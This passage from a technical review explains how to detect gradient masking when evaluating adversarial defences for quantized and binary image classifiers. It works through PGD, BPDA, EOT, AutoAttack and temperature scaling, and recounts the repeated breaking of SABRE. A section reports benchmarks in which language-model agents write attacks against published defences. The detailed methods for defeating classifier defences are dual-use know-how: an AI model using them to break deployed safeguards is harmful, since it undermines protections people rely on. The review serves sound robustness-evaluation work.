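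A software bug can also hide successful attacks. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image, even if the model classified it correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. Keeping the best image found so far fixes this. For a randomised defence, the best image is the one with the highest average loss over many random draws.

### Then, weaker attacks

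PGD should beat the single-step FGSM. If it doesn't, PGD is probably stuck at a local maximum or contains a mistake.

A white-box attack should also beat attacks that use less information, because an attacker who has the gradient is free to ignore it. Carlini and colleagues suggest three kinds of comparison:

- Random noise within the budget, with at least 10,000 tries per image. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more.
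- Transfer attacks from a model as similar as possible to the defended one. For a quantized network, its full-precision version is a natural choice.
- Gradient-free attacks, including one that sees only the chosen label and not the scores.

If any of these attacks succeeds where the white-box attack fails, the gradient is probably masked. The evaluator should compare the attacks image by image, because a white-box attack with a higher average success rate can still fail on images where a weaker attack succeeds.

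### Last, larger budgets and more computation

Raising the perturbation limit ε should never lower the attack's success rate, and with no limit the rate should reach 100%. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays above chance at that point, the attack is faulty.

Pintor and colleagues ran attacks with no limit on perturbation size against six published models with high reported robustness, using ten images per model. For each model, the attack failed on two to ten of the images. These failures show that the attack can get stuck, but not how far a better one would lower accuracy at the normal perturbation budget.

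Finally, the evaluator doubles the number of steps, the number of random restarts and the number of draws k, and checks that accuracy stays the same. Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million. They advise at least ten random starting points.

Pintor and colleagues used their alarms to repair several evaluations that other researchers had already shown to be wrong. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 test images.

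| Defence | Main faults in the original attack | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradient lost to numerical instability | 95% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attacked the undefended network | 74% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Single gradients on a jagged loss | 67% | 9% |
| Ensemble with diverse members | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
| Random image transformations | No averaging over draws | 32% | 0% |

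The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all still triggered two warnings, one for incomplete convergence and one for failing even with no limit on perturbation size. The attack was indeed too weak, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the accuracy of a network with this defence to 0% by averaging over ten times as many perturbations.

### Checks that a masked model can pass

A quantized model can pass most of these checks while its gradients are still masked. Doubling the number of steps is the easiest check to pass, because if the gradient is zero, PGD never changes the image and accuracy stays the same. FGSM doesn't change the image either, so the model also passes the check that PGD does no worse than FGSM.

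A nonzero gradient is little evidence that the attack was strong enough if the attacker uses STE or the network has skip connections, because either can produce such a gradient even when it doesn't help the attack.

Another test from Pintor and colleagues measures how much the loss varies within a very small distance of the image. The test is meant to catch jagged losses, but hard rounding makes the loss flat. For a CIFAR-10 image with evenly spread pixel values and 2-bit rounding, a random change of the size they use would push a pixel across a threshold only about one time in eight.

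Gradient-free attacks can fail when the white-box attack does, because rounding and noise also hide the small differences in score that many of them rely on. The purifier by Yoon and colleagues passed the gradient-free check because that attack was even weaker than the identity attack. An attack that makes larger changes, such as Square, is a better test of a rounded model.

Even the unlimited attack can succeed when the gradient is zero, giving false reassurance that the attack works. If PGD starts from a random point and the budget covers the whole pixel range, it replaces the image with noise before taking a step, and the noise alone makes the classifier fail. Starting from the original image avoids this.

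Measuring the loss across a bin gives a check that is harder to pass by accident, because it compares the surrogate with the real defence, but it tests only a few directions around a few images. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn against following it without thinking about the particular defence.

### Four faults in one defence

SABRE, a defence accepted at a leading computer-security conference in 2024, filters each image before passing it to an adversarially trained network. Its designers reported that the best attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found warning signs in the published results. Accuracy was about 93% at ε = 0.5, where no classifier can beat guessing. Accuracy was also higher under 100-step PGD than under FGSM. On a speech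 dataset, the model scored 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under 20-step PGD.

The evaluation code applied BPDA to the filter, with the identity as the surrogate. But the filter was already differentiable, so the surrogate replaced a useful gradient with a much worse one. When Carlini removed the surrogate, accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5% with the original 7 steps and to 0% with 100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell to 0%.

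The designers then added a rounding step that their paper had not mentioned. It rounded MNIST pixels to 0 or 1 and CIFAR-10 pixels to one decimal place, using a function meant to be differentiable. In the code, this function is a staircase minus c·x, where x is the pixel value and c is a small constant. The staircase is flat between jumps, so the function's slope is −c almost everywhere, even though its output rises from one level to the next. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moved every pixel the wrong way, however small c was. Measuring how the loss changes across a bin would have exposed this.

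Carlini repaired the attack by using the identity surrogate for the rounding function. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell to 0% for a model that Carlini had trained with the designers' code. On MNIST, it also fell to 0% when the pixels had eleven levels. When they had only two, the attack succeeded 21% of the time, because a change of 0.3 can't move most MNIST pixels across the threshold at 1/2.

Carlini compares the 21% with a 13% success rate that other researchers published in 2017 for two-level rounding alone, and concludes that SABRE made the rounding less robust. But the 2017 attack predates BPDA, so some of the difference may come from a better attack.

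In late May 2024, the designers released a third version, which rounded to eight levels inside the filter without smoothing. The gradient was exactly zero, and PGD appeared to leave 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini deleted the rounding line during the attack and restored it for the final test, which reduced accuracy to 0%. This amounts to using the identity in both passes, which had failed against some other defences but was enough here.

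The fourth version, in June, had no rounding. PGD now raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100%, so Carlini negated the step size to move the image against the gradient. Accuracy fell to 4%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Carlini did not establish why the gradients pointed the wrong way, but suggested that retraining might have caused it.

SABRE's designers replied that it filters more strongly when it detects more noise, which could explain why accuracy rose under attack. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini answered that any attacker who can compute gradients can also run an attack that doesn't use them.

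### What AutoAttack covers

SABRE's designers had also used AutoAttack, which is a common substitute for an adaptive attack. It runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a loss based on ratios between logits, aimed at each of nine wrong labels in turn. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change this loss, so overconfidence can't remove its gradient.
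- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square, with 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers and measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported for all but two models. For 13 models, accuracy was more than ten percentage points below the reported figure. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

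If a model rounds its input and the evaluator supplies no surrogate, AutoAttack's first three attacks get a zero gradient and only Square can make progress. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, flags a result when Square lowers accuracy further than the gradient-based attacks do. According to Pintor and colleagues, AutoAttack also warns about zero gradients and randomness.

Even with a surrogate gradient, Auto-PGD can lose progress against coarse rounding. At set intervals, it halves its step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss. A step that moves pixels closer to their rounding thresholds without crossing them leaves the loss unchanged, so Auto-PGD counts it as a failure and may undo it.

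AutoAttack has a separate mode for random models that averages over 20 draws. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that this mode runs only two versions of Auto-PGD, so it includes no gradient-free attack that could reveal masking. Both the standard and the random mode overstated the robustness of their random transformations.

### What to report

A reader can't judge a robust accuracy figure without knowing how the evaluator produced it. The evaluator should state the surrogate used for each non-differentiable operation, the number of draws k, the number of attack steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the loss. They should also explain how they counted success against a randomised defence. Carlini and colleagues also ask for the code and the trained model.

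The main accuracy figure should use the most effective attack on each image, not the attack that is most effective on average. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but break entirely different images, the model's accuracy against an attacker who can use both is 20%.

When a defence is randomised, choosing the best attack for each image can exaggerate the attack's success, because each extra attack is another chance for the model to make a random error. The evaluator should therefore choose the best attack using one set of random draws and score it on new ones.

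*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that view web-shop pages. Its attacks use BPDA for JPEG compression and two draws per step for random defences. For each page, it takes the worst result from two adaptive attacks and one that ignores the defence, scored on fresh noise. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker unaware of the defence and 8.3% in the worst case. With Gaussian noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. Two draws are few, so a stronger attack might lower the 12.1% further.

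### Attacks written by language models

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because the attack must be adjusted to each defence. Language models can now do part of this work. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot from the SABRE paper, and the model identified the impossible accuracy at ε = 0.5 and the higher accuracy under attack. However, the prompt had directed GPT-4 to a particular figure or paragraph and told it to look for a flaw.

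*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could write the attacks on their own. The best combination of agents broke 87% of defences that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 37% of defences in their original research code. The best single model named in the paper, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% and 30%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

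An earlier version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where agents got stuck. It had 24 exercises and 51 real defences, and counted a defence as broken if the attack cut accuracy to less than half its clean value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first required stage, running the defence, for 31 of the 51 real defences. It then made 22 differentiable, carried out FGSM on 13 and extended it to PGD on 11.

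When the agent could run a defence but not differentiate it, the cause was almost always a non-differentiable step with no obvious replacement. In one case, it wrote a surrogate gradient that was just the sum of the input pixels, which was nonzero but useless as an attack direction. The agent never found a fix when a gradient existed but gave no useful direction. Most of the checks above are meant to detect this problem.

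*Claudini* (2026) used agents to improve the attack algorithms themselves. It gave them more than 30 published attacks on language models and let them write, test and revise new ones. The best new algorithms beat all the published ones, including versions with automatically tuned settings. *Claudini* argues that every evaluation of a defence should now include such a search. Its attacks search over text, so they don't test whether an agent can repair a masked gradient in an image classifier. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning known methods, and the agents did much worse without the published attacks to work from. Tramèr and colleagues had also defeated thirteen defences using known methods, once they had worked out how to apply those methods to each defence.

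## Results for defences that quantize the input

When a defence rounds only its input, the rest of the network is differentiable, so the attacker needs a surrogate gradient only for the rounding step. Most defences of this kind have lost all or most of their accuracy to such an attack. However, rounding can give robustness that no attack can break if the input values lie far enough from the rounding thresholds.

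### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, reported raising the best white-box accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%, and on MNIST from 93.20% to 94.30%. They started from the theory that neural networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear. In a linear model, an attacker who changes every pixel by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With thousands of pixels, this shift can be large even when ε is tiny.

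Plain rounding still feeds the network one number per pixel, which it multiplies by the same weight at every level. Thermometer encoding replaces the number with a row of zeros and ones, so that each level has a weight of its own. With l levels, entry k of the code is

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 exceeds the first six thresholds (0.1 to 0.6), so its thermometer code is 1111110000. An earlier workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* swaps the zeros and ones to give 0000001111, which carries the same information. The designers did not expect the robustness to come from discarding detail, because 256 levels would preserve an ordinary 8-bit image completely. Their experiments used 16 levels.

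PGD gets no gradient through this code, so the designers wrote their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). It represents each pixel as a mixture of the allowed codes, follows the gradient over the mixtures, and moves each pixel to the nearest allowed code at the end. They ran it for seven steps on CIFAR-10, both to test models and to train them on adversarial examples.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, with this surrogate:

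τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For 0.66, the surrogate's ten values are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Their paper states that rounding these values down gives the true code, but they are all below 1, so rounding down would give ten zeros. Rounding up gives the true code, 1111110000, and Wiyatno and colleagues use rounding up in their version of the formula. The error does not affect the attack, which uses the true code in the forward pass and the surrogate only for its gradient in the backward pass.

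That slope is 1 for every level below the pixel's value and 0 for every level above it, so the pixel's gradient is the sum of the network's gradients for all the entries that are already switched on. This is crude because it includes entries far below the pixel's value, which no allowed change could switch off, and leaves out the next entry up, which a slight brightening might switch on. A pixel darker than the first threshold has zero gradient. The attack still worked, as the table of accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 shows.

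| Model | LS-PGA | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Without adversarial training, accuracy had already fallen to 1% at half the budget, so the encoding gave no measurable benefit over an undefended network. With adversarial training, the encoding reduced accuracy to 30%, compared with 47% or 50% (the paper gives both figures) for an ordinary adversarially trained network. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the attack used in training, because a model trained only against LS-PGA does not learn to resist stronger attacks.

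In the original results, adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network and transferred to the encoded one left 67% accuracy, well below the 80% left by the supposedly stronger white-box attack. This was a warning sign, but the defence passed another common check. The workshop paper reports that running the attack on MNIST for more than 40 steps had no effect.

The 16 quantization levels were also too closely spaced to block many pixel changes. The thresholds are 1/16 (0.0625) apart, and an attack budget of 0.031 is just under half that. If pixel values were spread evenly, an attacker could push about 93% of them over a threshold.

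### Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value from eight bits to fewer. Guo and colleagues tested it on ImageNet in 2018, along with JPEG compression and three random transformations. The best of these five defences kept over 60% accuracy against attacks whose changes had an ℓ2 norm of about 1% of the image's.

Athalye and colleagues bypassed bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression with the identity surrogate, and used EOT against the random transformations, adding a surrogate where one was needed. Even with the strongest of the five defences, accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, and the network gave every image the wrong label that the attackers had picked. That budget is given as 0.005 per pixel value on average in the summary table, which is little more than one step on the 0–255 scale,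 and as 0.05 in the text. The smaller figure fits a 1% change to an image of medium brightness.

An ℓ2 limit suits an attack on rounding because it restricts the total change rather than the change to each pixel. The attacker can leave most pixels alone and concentrate the change on those near a threshold.

JPEG compression rounds the strengths of frequencies instead of pixel values. It cuts the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result. The steps are larger for fine patterns because people notice errors in them less.

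Whether a perturbation survives compression therefore depends on its shape. With a budget of 4/255 and the standard table of step sizes for brightness at quality 50, brightening a whole block by four levels raises the strength of the flat pattern by 32. The step size for that pattern is 16, so the change always survives. The same budget used on the finest pattern changes its strength by about 26. The step size there is 99, so if the pattern was absent from the original block, the compression rounds the change away. An attack that doesn't account for the compression wastes part of its budget on fine patterns.

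*DRIFT*, whose random defence was discussed earlier, also tested JPEG compression at quality 50 on four ImageNet classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Two of the classifiers are vision transformers, a newer design than the 2018 networks.

| Network | No attack | PGD unaware of the compression | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-v2 | 44.97% | 41.27% | 0% |
| Inception-v3 | 76.72% | 37.57% | 0% |
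| DeiT-S | 80.95% | 19.05% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.07% | 35.45% | 0% |

AutoAttack with BPDA also reduced accuracy to 0% on all four. The paper lists both adaptive attacks as BPDA with EOT, but JPEG compression has no randomness to average over, so the attacks succeed because of BPDA's surrogate.

Coarser compression helped only against the unaware attacker. At quality 75, where the quantization steps are smaller, unaware PGD left 35.45% accuracy on ResNet-v2 and between 2.65% and 8.47% on the other three networks. An evaluator who tested only with that attack would have concluded that stronger quantization makes a network more robust. Results from the gradient-free Square attack would have cast doubt on that conclusion, at least on ResNet-v2 at quality 50, where it left 8.47% accuracy compared with 41.27% for unaware PGD.

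### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing, which Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed in 2017, uses rounding to detect adversarial examples. The defence runs the network on the original image and on a "squeezed" copy, made for example by reducing the bit depth or smoothing the image. It rejects the image if the two outputs differ by more than a set amount. Squeezing should remove the effect of a delicate perturbation but barely change the output for an ordinary image.

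This works only if the attacker doesn't know about the comparison. An attacker who knows about it can aim for the same wrong label on both copies by adding their two losses and using STE for the rounded one. He, Wei and colleagues attacked feature squeezing this way later in 2017 and found adversarial examples with small perturbations. Their study covered several defences that combine weaker ones, and Athalye and colleagues cite it for the conclusion that such a combination is usually not much stronger than its strongest component.

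If bit-depth reduction is the only squeezer, the attacker can more simply submit an image whose pixels already sit on the quantizer's levels. Rounding then changes nothing, so the model's outputs with and without squeezing are identical and the detector measures no difference. With five bits, the levels are 1/31 apart. A budget of 8/255 nearly always puts two levels within reach of each pixel, so the attacker can search among the combinations.

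### Codebooks fitted to the data

Evenly spaced levels do not depend on the images they are meant to protect. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) shows why this is a problem, using single-pixel images whose values are close to 0.6 in one class and close to 1 in the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns them all into 1, so the classifier can no longer distinguish the two classes.

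The paper instead bases the levels, or codewords, on the density of pixel values in the dataset, and replaces each pixel with the nearest codeword. In the example, codewords at 0.6 and 1 would put the threshold at 0.8. Both classes would then be about 0.2 from the threshold, so the defence would remove any perturbation smaller than that.

The example works because no image has a pixel near 0.8. Photographs contain pixels of every brightness, so wherever the codewords lie, many pixels fall close to the midpoint between two of them. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* concluded that even fitted codebooks do poorly against strong attacks, and that the approach is unlikely to work except on the simplest datasets.

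### When rounding gives exact robustness

The condition for a guarantee is easy to state. Rounding erases every perturbation within the budget ε if each input value is more than ε away from its nearest threshold:

|xᵢ − t| > ε for every input value i and every threshold t

If every input value is more than ε from the nearest quantization threshold, a perturbation δ that changes each value by at most ε can't move any of them across a threshold. Then Q(x + δ) = Q(x), so the network receives the same input as before and no such perturbation can change its answer. If the input values already sit on evenly spaced levels a distance Δ apart, the condition becomes ε < Δ/2.

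The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If some values can cross, the network may still classify every resulting image correctly, but the rounding no longer guarantees it.

MNIST digits nearly meet the condition because most of their pixels are close to black or white, and rounding to two levels leaves only one threshold, at 1/2. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can flip only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, which lie mainly along the edges of the pen strokes. This is why two-level rounding blocked most attacks on SABRE's MNIST model.

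Even quantizing to two levels is not enough to protect natural images. If the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could push about 6% of them, or 193, across the rounding threshold at 1/2. The chance that an image had no such values is effectively zero. Rounding would protect the other 94%, but each flipped value would change by 1. Flipping all 193 would move the rounded image by an ℓ2 distance of about 13.9, eight times the maximum of 1.74 without rounding.

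More levels make each jump smaller but bring more values within the attacker's reach. The finest case is the ordinary 8-bit image, where rounding to 256 levels completely removes any change smaller than 1/510, but a budget of 8/255 is sixteen times as large.

*Quantum Parity Representations* (Kim, Knitter et al., 2026) reports a case that fully meets the condition. Its classifiers take strings of bits and compute parity features. Each feature is +1 if an even number of certain chosen bits are 1, and −1 if an odd number are. The attacker may add a fraction to each bit, and the defence rounds the result back to 0 or 1. Since Δ = 1, the guarantee holds for any ε below 0.5.

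Kim and colleagues tested this with FGSM. Accuracy stayed exactly at its clean level up to ε = 0.3 and dropped sharply at 0.5, while parity models without rounding could lose much of their accuracy at smaller ε. The argument for robustness covers every attack, and the experiment only confirms that the code works as intended. Without such an argument, a single-step attack would normally be far too weak to support a claim of robustness.

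The guarantee is narrow, though. Kim and colleagues attribute it to how the model receives its input, not to the features it has learned. An attacker would more plausibly flip a bit of binary data than add 0.3 to it. Flipping one bit reverses the sign of every parity feature that includes it, so these models may be very sensitive to changes that rounding does not remove.

### Rounding body coordinates and features

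*QCLR*, the October 2026 defence for recognising human actions, takes as its input a sequence of frames, each with the three-dimensional positions of a skeleton's 25 joints. It is a module that fits into three existing models, SkeletonCLR, AimCLR and ActCLR, which learn mostly from unlabelled recordings. It quantizes at two levels:

- It rounds every coordinate to the nearest 0.1.
- Inside the network, it replaces each vector describing a body posture with the nearest of 512 learned vectors, and each vector describing motion over time with the nearest of 256. A further branch, whose output stays continuous, helps to set weights that say how much each motion feature counts. The module rounds these weights to the nearest 0.001.

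The researchers attacked the module with STE through all of these steps. They ran PGD for 300 iterations with a budget of 0.01 per coordinate, and SMART, an attack designed for skeleton data, for 300 iterations. They ran Auto-PGD with AutoAttack's loss based on ratios between logits (APGD-DLR) for 100 iterations with a budget of only 0.005. The table gives attack success rates for SkeletonCLR on NTU-60, a set of 60 actions, counting only recordings that the model classified correctly before the attack.

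| What the model quantizes | Accuracy without attack | PGD | SMART | APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.3% | 99.98% | 100% | 99.42% |
| Coordinates | 70.64% | 84.46% | 100% | 59.93% |
| Features | 72.95% | 5.94% | 3.28% | 100% |
| Both | 71.02% | 5.99% | 4.13% | 54.86% |

With only the features quantized, PGD succeeded on 6% of the recordings with a budget of 0.01, while APGD-DLR succeeded on all of them with a budget of 0.005. Adversarial examples therefore existed within PGD's budget for every recording, and the apparent robustness to PGD was entirely gradient masking. The other two models gave similar results, with PGD succeeding on 10% and 1% of the recordings and APGD-DLR on 97% and 100%.

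The complete module's true vulnerability at a budget of 0.01 is at least 54.86%, nine times what PGD found. Its robust accuracy over all recordings is at most 32% based on APGD-DLR, compared with an estimate of about 67% from PGD. That is still better than the alternatives in the paper. Under the same attack, SkeletonCLR had a robust accuracy of 0.4% without a defence and about 10% with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Across the three models and three datasets, APGD-DLR succeeded against the complete module on 31% to 67% of recordings.

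The researchers argue that the remaining robustness is real, because rounding removes any perturbation that leaves a coordinate within its bin. Their results with different rounding steps fit this account. If coordinates were spread evenly, the share that an attacker could push over a threshold would be twice the budget divided by the rounding step. The table compares this share with the success of APGD-DLR against the complete module on SkeletonCLR.

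| Rounding step | Coordinates within reach of a threshold | APGD-DLR success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 89.09% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 67.62% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 54.86% |

But masking would produce the same trend, because coarser rounding can erase more of Auto-PGD's progress. The researchers say that rounding the input hinders attacks that adapt their step size. SMART succeeded on every recording when only the coordinates were quantized, so rounding them does not stop all attacks, though the paper does not state SMART's perturbation budget.

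The gradient-free test is inconclusive. The researchers used BASAR, which always produces a misclassified recording and keeps the change as small as it can. The average movement of a joint rose from 0.09 for the undefended SkeletonCLR to 0.36 with the complete module. With only the features quantized, it was 0.06, so feature quantization made BASAR's task slightly easier, which is more evidence that it only masks gradients. But BASAR searches along the boundary between two labels in small moves, and rounding can hide their effect. BASAR also makes larger changes than necessary. Under APGD-DLR's budget, a joint can move by at most 0.009, and that was enough to fool the undefended model on 99% of recordings. If the paper measures both on the same scale, BASAR's average movement on that model was ten times this limit.

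An attack that combined the strengths of the paper's attacks could narrow the range. Quantizing the features stopped PGD and SMART but not APGD-DLR, and rounding the coordinates slowed APGD-DLR but not SMART, so among these attacks each layer hinders at least one that the other doesn't. The paper doesn't test PGD with the ratio-based loss and a fixed step size, which would avoid Auto-PGD's trouble with flat stretches. It also doesn't run APGD-DLR at the larger budget of 0.01 or transfer adversarial examples from the unquantized models.

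## Results for networks with binary weights and activations

Binary neural networks round each weight, and often each activation, to one of two values, which makes them small and fast enough for cheap devices. The loss of accuracy can be small. *SURGE* (2026) reports 93.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations, compared with 94.8% at full precision. Binary networks were hard to attack in early tests, but much of the difficulty came from the loss function rather than the rounding.

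### Early claims and doubts

In 2017, Galloway and colleagues suggested that binary networks resist some attacks better than full-precision ones and do about as well in the worst case. They attacked MNIST classifiers with FGSM at ε = 0.3, using STE to estimate the gradient. The binary networks kept 59% to 78% accuracy, depending on their size, while the full-precision ones kept 17% to 22%.

Galloway and colleagues suspected gradient masking because the binary networks' logits were about four times as large as normal. When they added a small learned scale factor to the hidden layers, the logits returned to normal size and accuracy under the same attack fell to between 11% and 16%. Transfer attacks also pointed to masking, since adversarial examples made on a small substitute network reduced the unscaled binary networks' accuracy to between 39% and 55%, lower than under the white-box attack.

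The stronger Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack works directly on the logits and looks for the smallest change to the input that produces a chosen wrong label. It reduced nearly all the full-precision networks to 0% accuracy within 100 iterations, but a binary network still had 19% accuracy after 1,000. Because the attack sets no limit on the size of the change, the 19% reflects a failure of the attack. Galloway and colleagues attributed this failure to the jagged gradients of binary activations.

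Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, wrote the attack as an integer program, which uses no gradients. Each hidden unit has a variable that is 0 or 1, and inequalities tie that variable to the sign of the unit's input. A solver then looks for the change within the budget that most favours a chosen wrong label. This finds the best possible attack, but only for tiny networks. At ε = 0.01, the solver took an average of 27 seconds per image for two hidden layers of 100 units, and 777 seconds for two layers of 200.

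Their faster method, IProp, works backwards from the last hidden layer. It picks a few units there whose values favour the correct label, and solves a small integer program to find values in the previous layer that would flip those units. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the image, then keeps the change if it improves the attack on the real network.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, IProp switched more test images to the chosen wrong label than repeated FGSM did, for nearly every network size and budget. Khalil and colleagues attributed the difference to the surrogate gradient. They plotted the outputs of a small binary network as one input value changed, and found that replacing each step with the clipped identity made the network behave quite differently. IProp's results showed that gradient attacks were missing adversarial examples, but the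 largest networks tested had only a few hundred units per layer.

### Ordinary PGD on larger networks

Gupta and Ajanthan tested image classifiers of a more typical size on CIFAR-10. They used the PGD settings described earlier, with a budget of 8/255 and a random start. The table shows accuracy without an attack, after one run of PGD, and after 20 runs from different random starts.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 20 starts |
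|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.46% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.18% | 26.98% | 17.91% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.67% | 8.57% | 1.94% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.31% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.53% | 47.32% | 38.49% |
| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.69% | 78.01% | 59.26% |

Neither adding steps nor tuning the step size improved the white-box attack. Adversarial examples transferred from the matching full-precision network worked better, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

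Something other than rounding or noise must have weakened PGD on the networks with binary weights alone. Rounding only the weights leaves the gradient with respect to the pixels intact, and these networks are deterministic.

### How large logits remove the gradient

The loss depends on the image through the logits, so its gradient is a product of two factors:

gradient = ψ · J, with ψ = p − y

J is the Jacobian, which contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each pixel value. The error signal ψ is the difference between the network's probabilities p and the correct answer y, which is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Softmax computes p by exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials, so ψ is almost zero when the correct logit is much larger than the others.

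Binary weights make this more likely because they can't be small. If a unit sums 1,000 inputs of size 1 with random weights of ±1, the result is typically about 32 in magnitude. With weights of ±0.03, it is about 1. Gupta and Ajanthan measured the singular values of J, which show how strongly small changes to the image affect the logits. The average was 35.3 for the ResNet-18 with binary weights and 8.1 for the full-precision version.

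STE can't fix this fault because it only supplies missing derivatives inside J, and the product of ψ and J is still zero if ψ is zero. EOT doesn't help either, because every draw from a deterministic network gives the same vanishing gradient.

The remedy is temperature scaling. As in the earlier test for overconfidence, the attacker rescales the logits without changing any classification, here by multiplying them all by a constant β > 0 before the softmax. The chain rule brings in one extra factor of β:

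gradient = ψ(β) · β · J, with ψ(β) = softmax(βa) − y

where a is the list of logits. If β is too large, the correct label's probability approaches 1 and ψ(β) vanishes. If β is too small, the probabilities become nearly equal and ψ(β) is large, but the factor β shrinks the gradient towards zero.

### A two-class example

Suppose an image has two pixels and the correct logit is 30 higher than the wrong one. Per unit increase in brightness, the two pixels change the correct logit by (600, 800) and the wrong logit by (−200, 400). These slopes are large because the two pixels stand in for thousands. The attacker wants to raise the wrong logit relative to the correct one. The wrong logit minus the correct one has slopes (−800, −400), so the attacker should darken both pixels.

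The wrong label has a probability of e⁻³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴. 32-bit arithmetic rounds the correct label's probability to exactly 1, so that label's entry in ψ is exactly zero. This leaves only the wrong label's entry, and the computed gradient is 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ × (−200, 400). PGD keeps only the signs, so it darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. At a budget of 8/255, this reduces the correct label's lead only from 30 to 17.5, so the attack fails.

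With β = 0.1, the scaled lead is 3 and the wrong label's probability is 0.047. The gradient becomes 0.1 × 0.047 × (−800, −400), or about (−3.8, −1.9). PGD now darkens both pixels, the unscaled lead falls to −7.6, and the network misclassifies the image.

If the lead were 110 instead of 30, the wrong label's probability would also be too small to represent as a 32-bit number, so the whole gradient would be zero and PGD would not change the input.

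A very small β does no harm here because PGD ignores the size of the gradient. With more labels, it can change the direction. Write k for the correct label and Jⱼ for the slopes of logit j. The gradient is then

β · Σⱼ pⱼ(β) · (Jⱼ − Jₖ), summed over the wrong labels j

so each wrong label counts in proportion to its probability. Suppose a third label trails the correct one by 90, and brightening the second pixel would raise its logit by 900 relative to the correct one. With β = 0.1, the nearer wrong label gets 99.8% of the weight, and PGD darkens the second pixel as it should. With β = 0.001, the two wrong labels get 51% and 49%, and PGD brightens it. The attack then spends its budget on a label it has little chance of reaching.

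### Two ways to choose the scale

Gupta and Ajanthan's simpler method, network Jacobian scaling, sets β to 1 divided by the average singular value of J, which they estimate from 100 test images. The scaled network then passes changes through without stretching or shrinking them much on average. To keep the error signal from vanishing, they also require the wrong labels to have a combined probability of more than ρ = 0.01. With d labels and a gap of γ between the highest and lowest logits, this holds whenever

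β < −ln[ ρ / ((d − 1)(1 − ρ)) ] / γ

In the two-class example, the average singular value is 707, which gives β = 0.0014. This is below the limit of 0.15, so the limit has no effect. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations, the average singular value was 1.11. The limit must have taken effect there, because the average after scaling was 0.22 instead of about 1.

The other method, Hessian norm scaling, tries 100 values of β for each image and picks the one that gives the largest Hessian norm. The Hessian holds the second derivatives of the loss, so when it is large, a small change to the image alters the gradient. Its norm shrinks to zero when β is very small or very large, and peaks in between. With two labels and a locally linear network, the norm is proportional to β²p(1 − p), which peaks when the scaled lead is about 2.4. In the example, that gives β = 0.08.

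Both methods are cheap. Making one FGSM example took 0.015 seconds without scaling, 0.016 with the Jacobian method and 0.093 with the Hessian method.

### Accuracy after scaling

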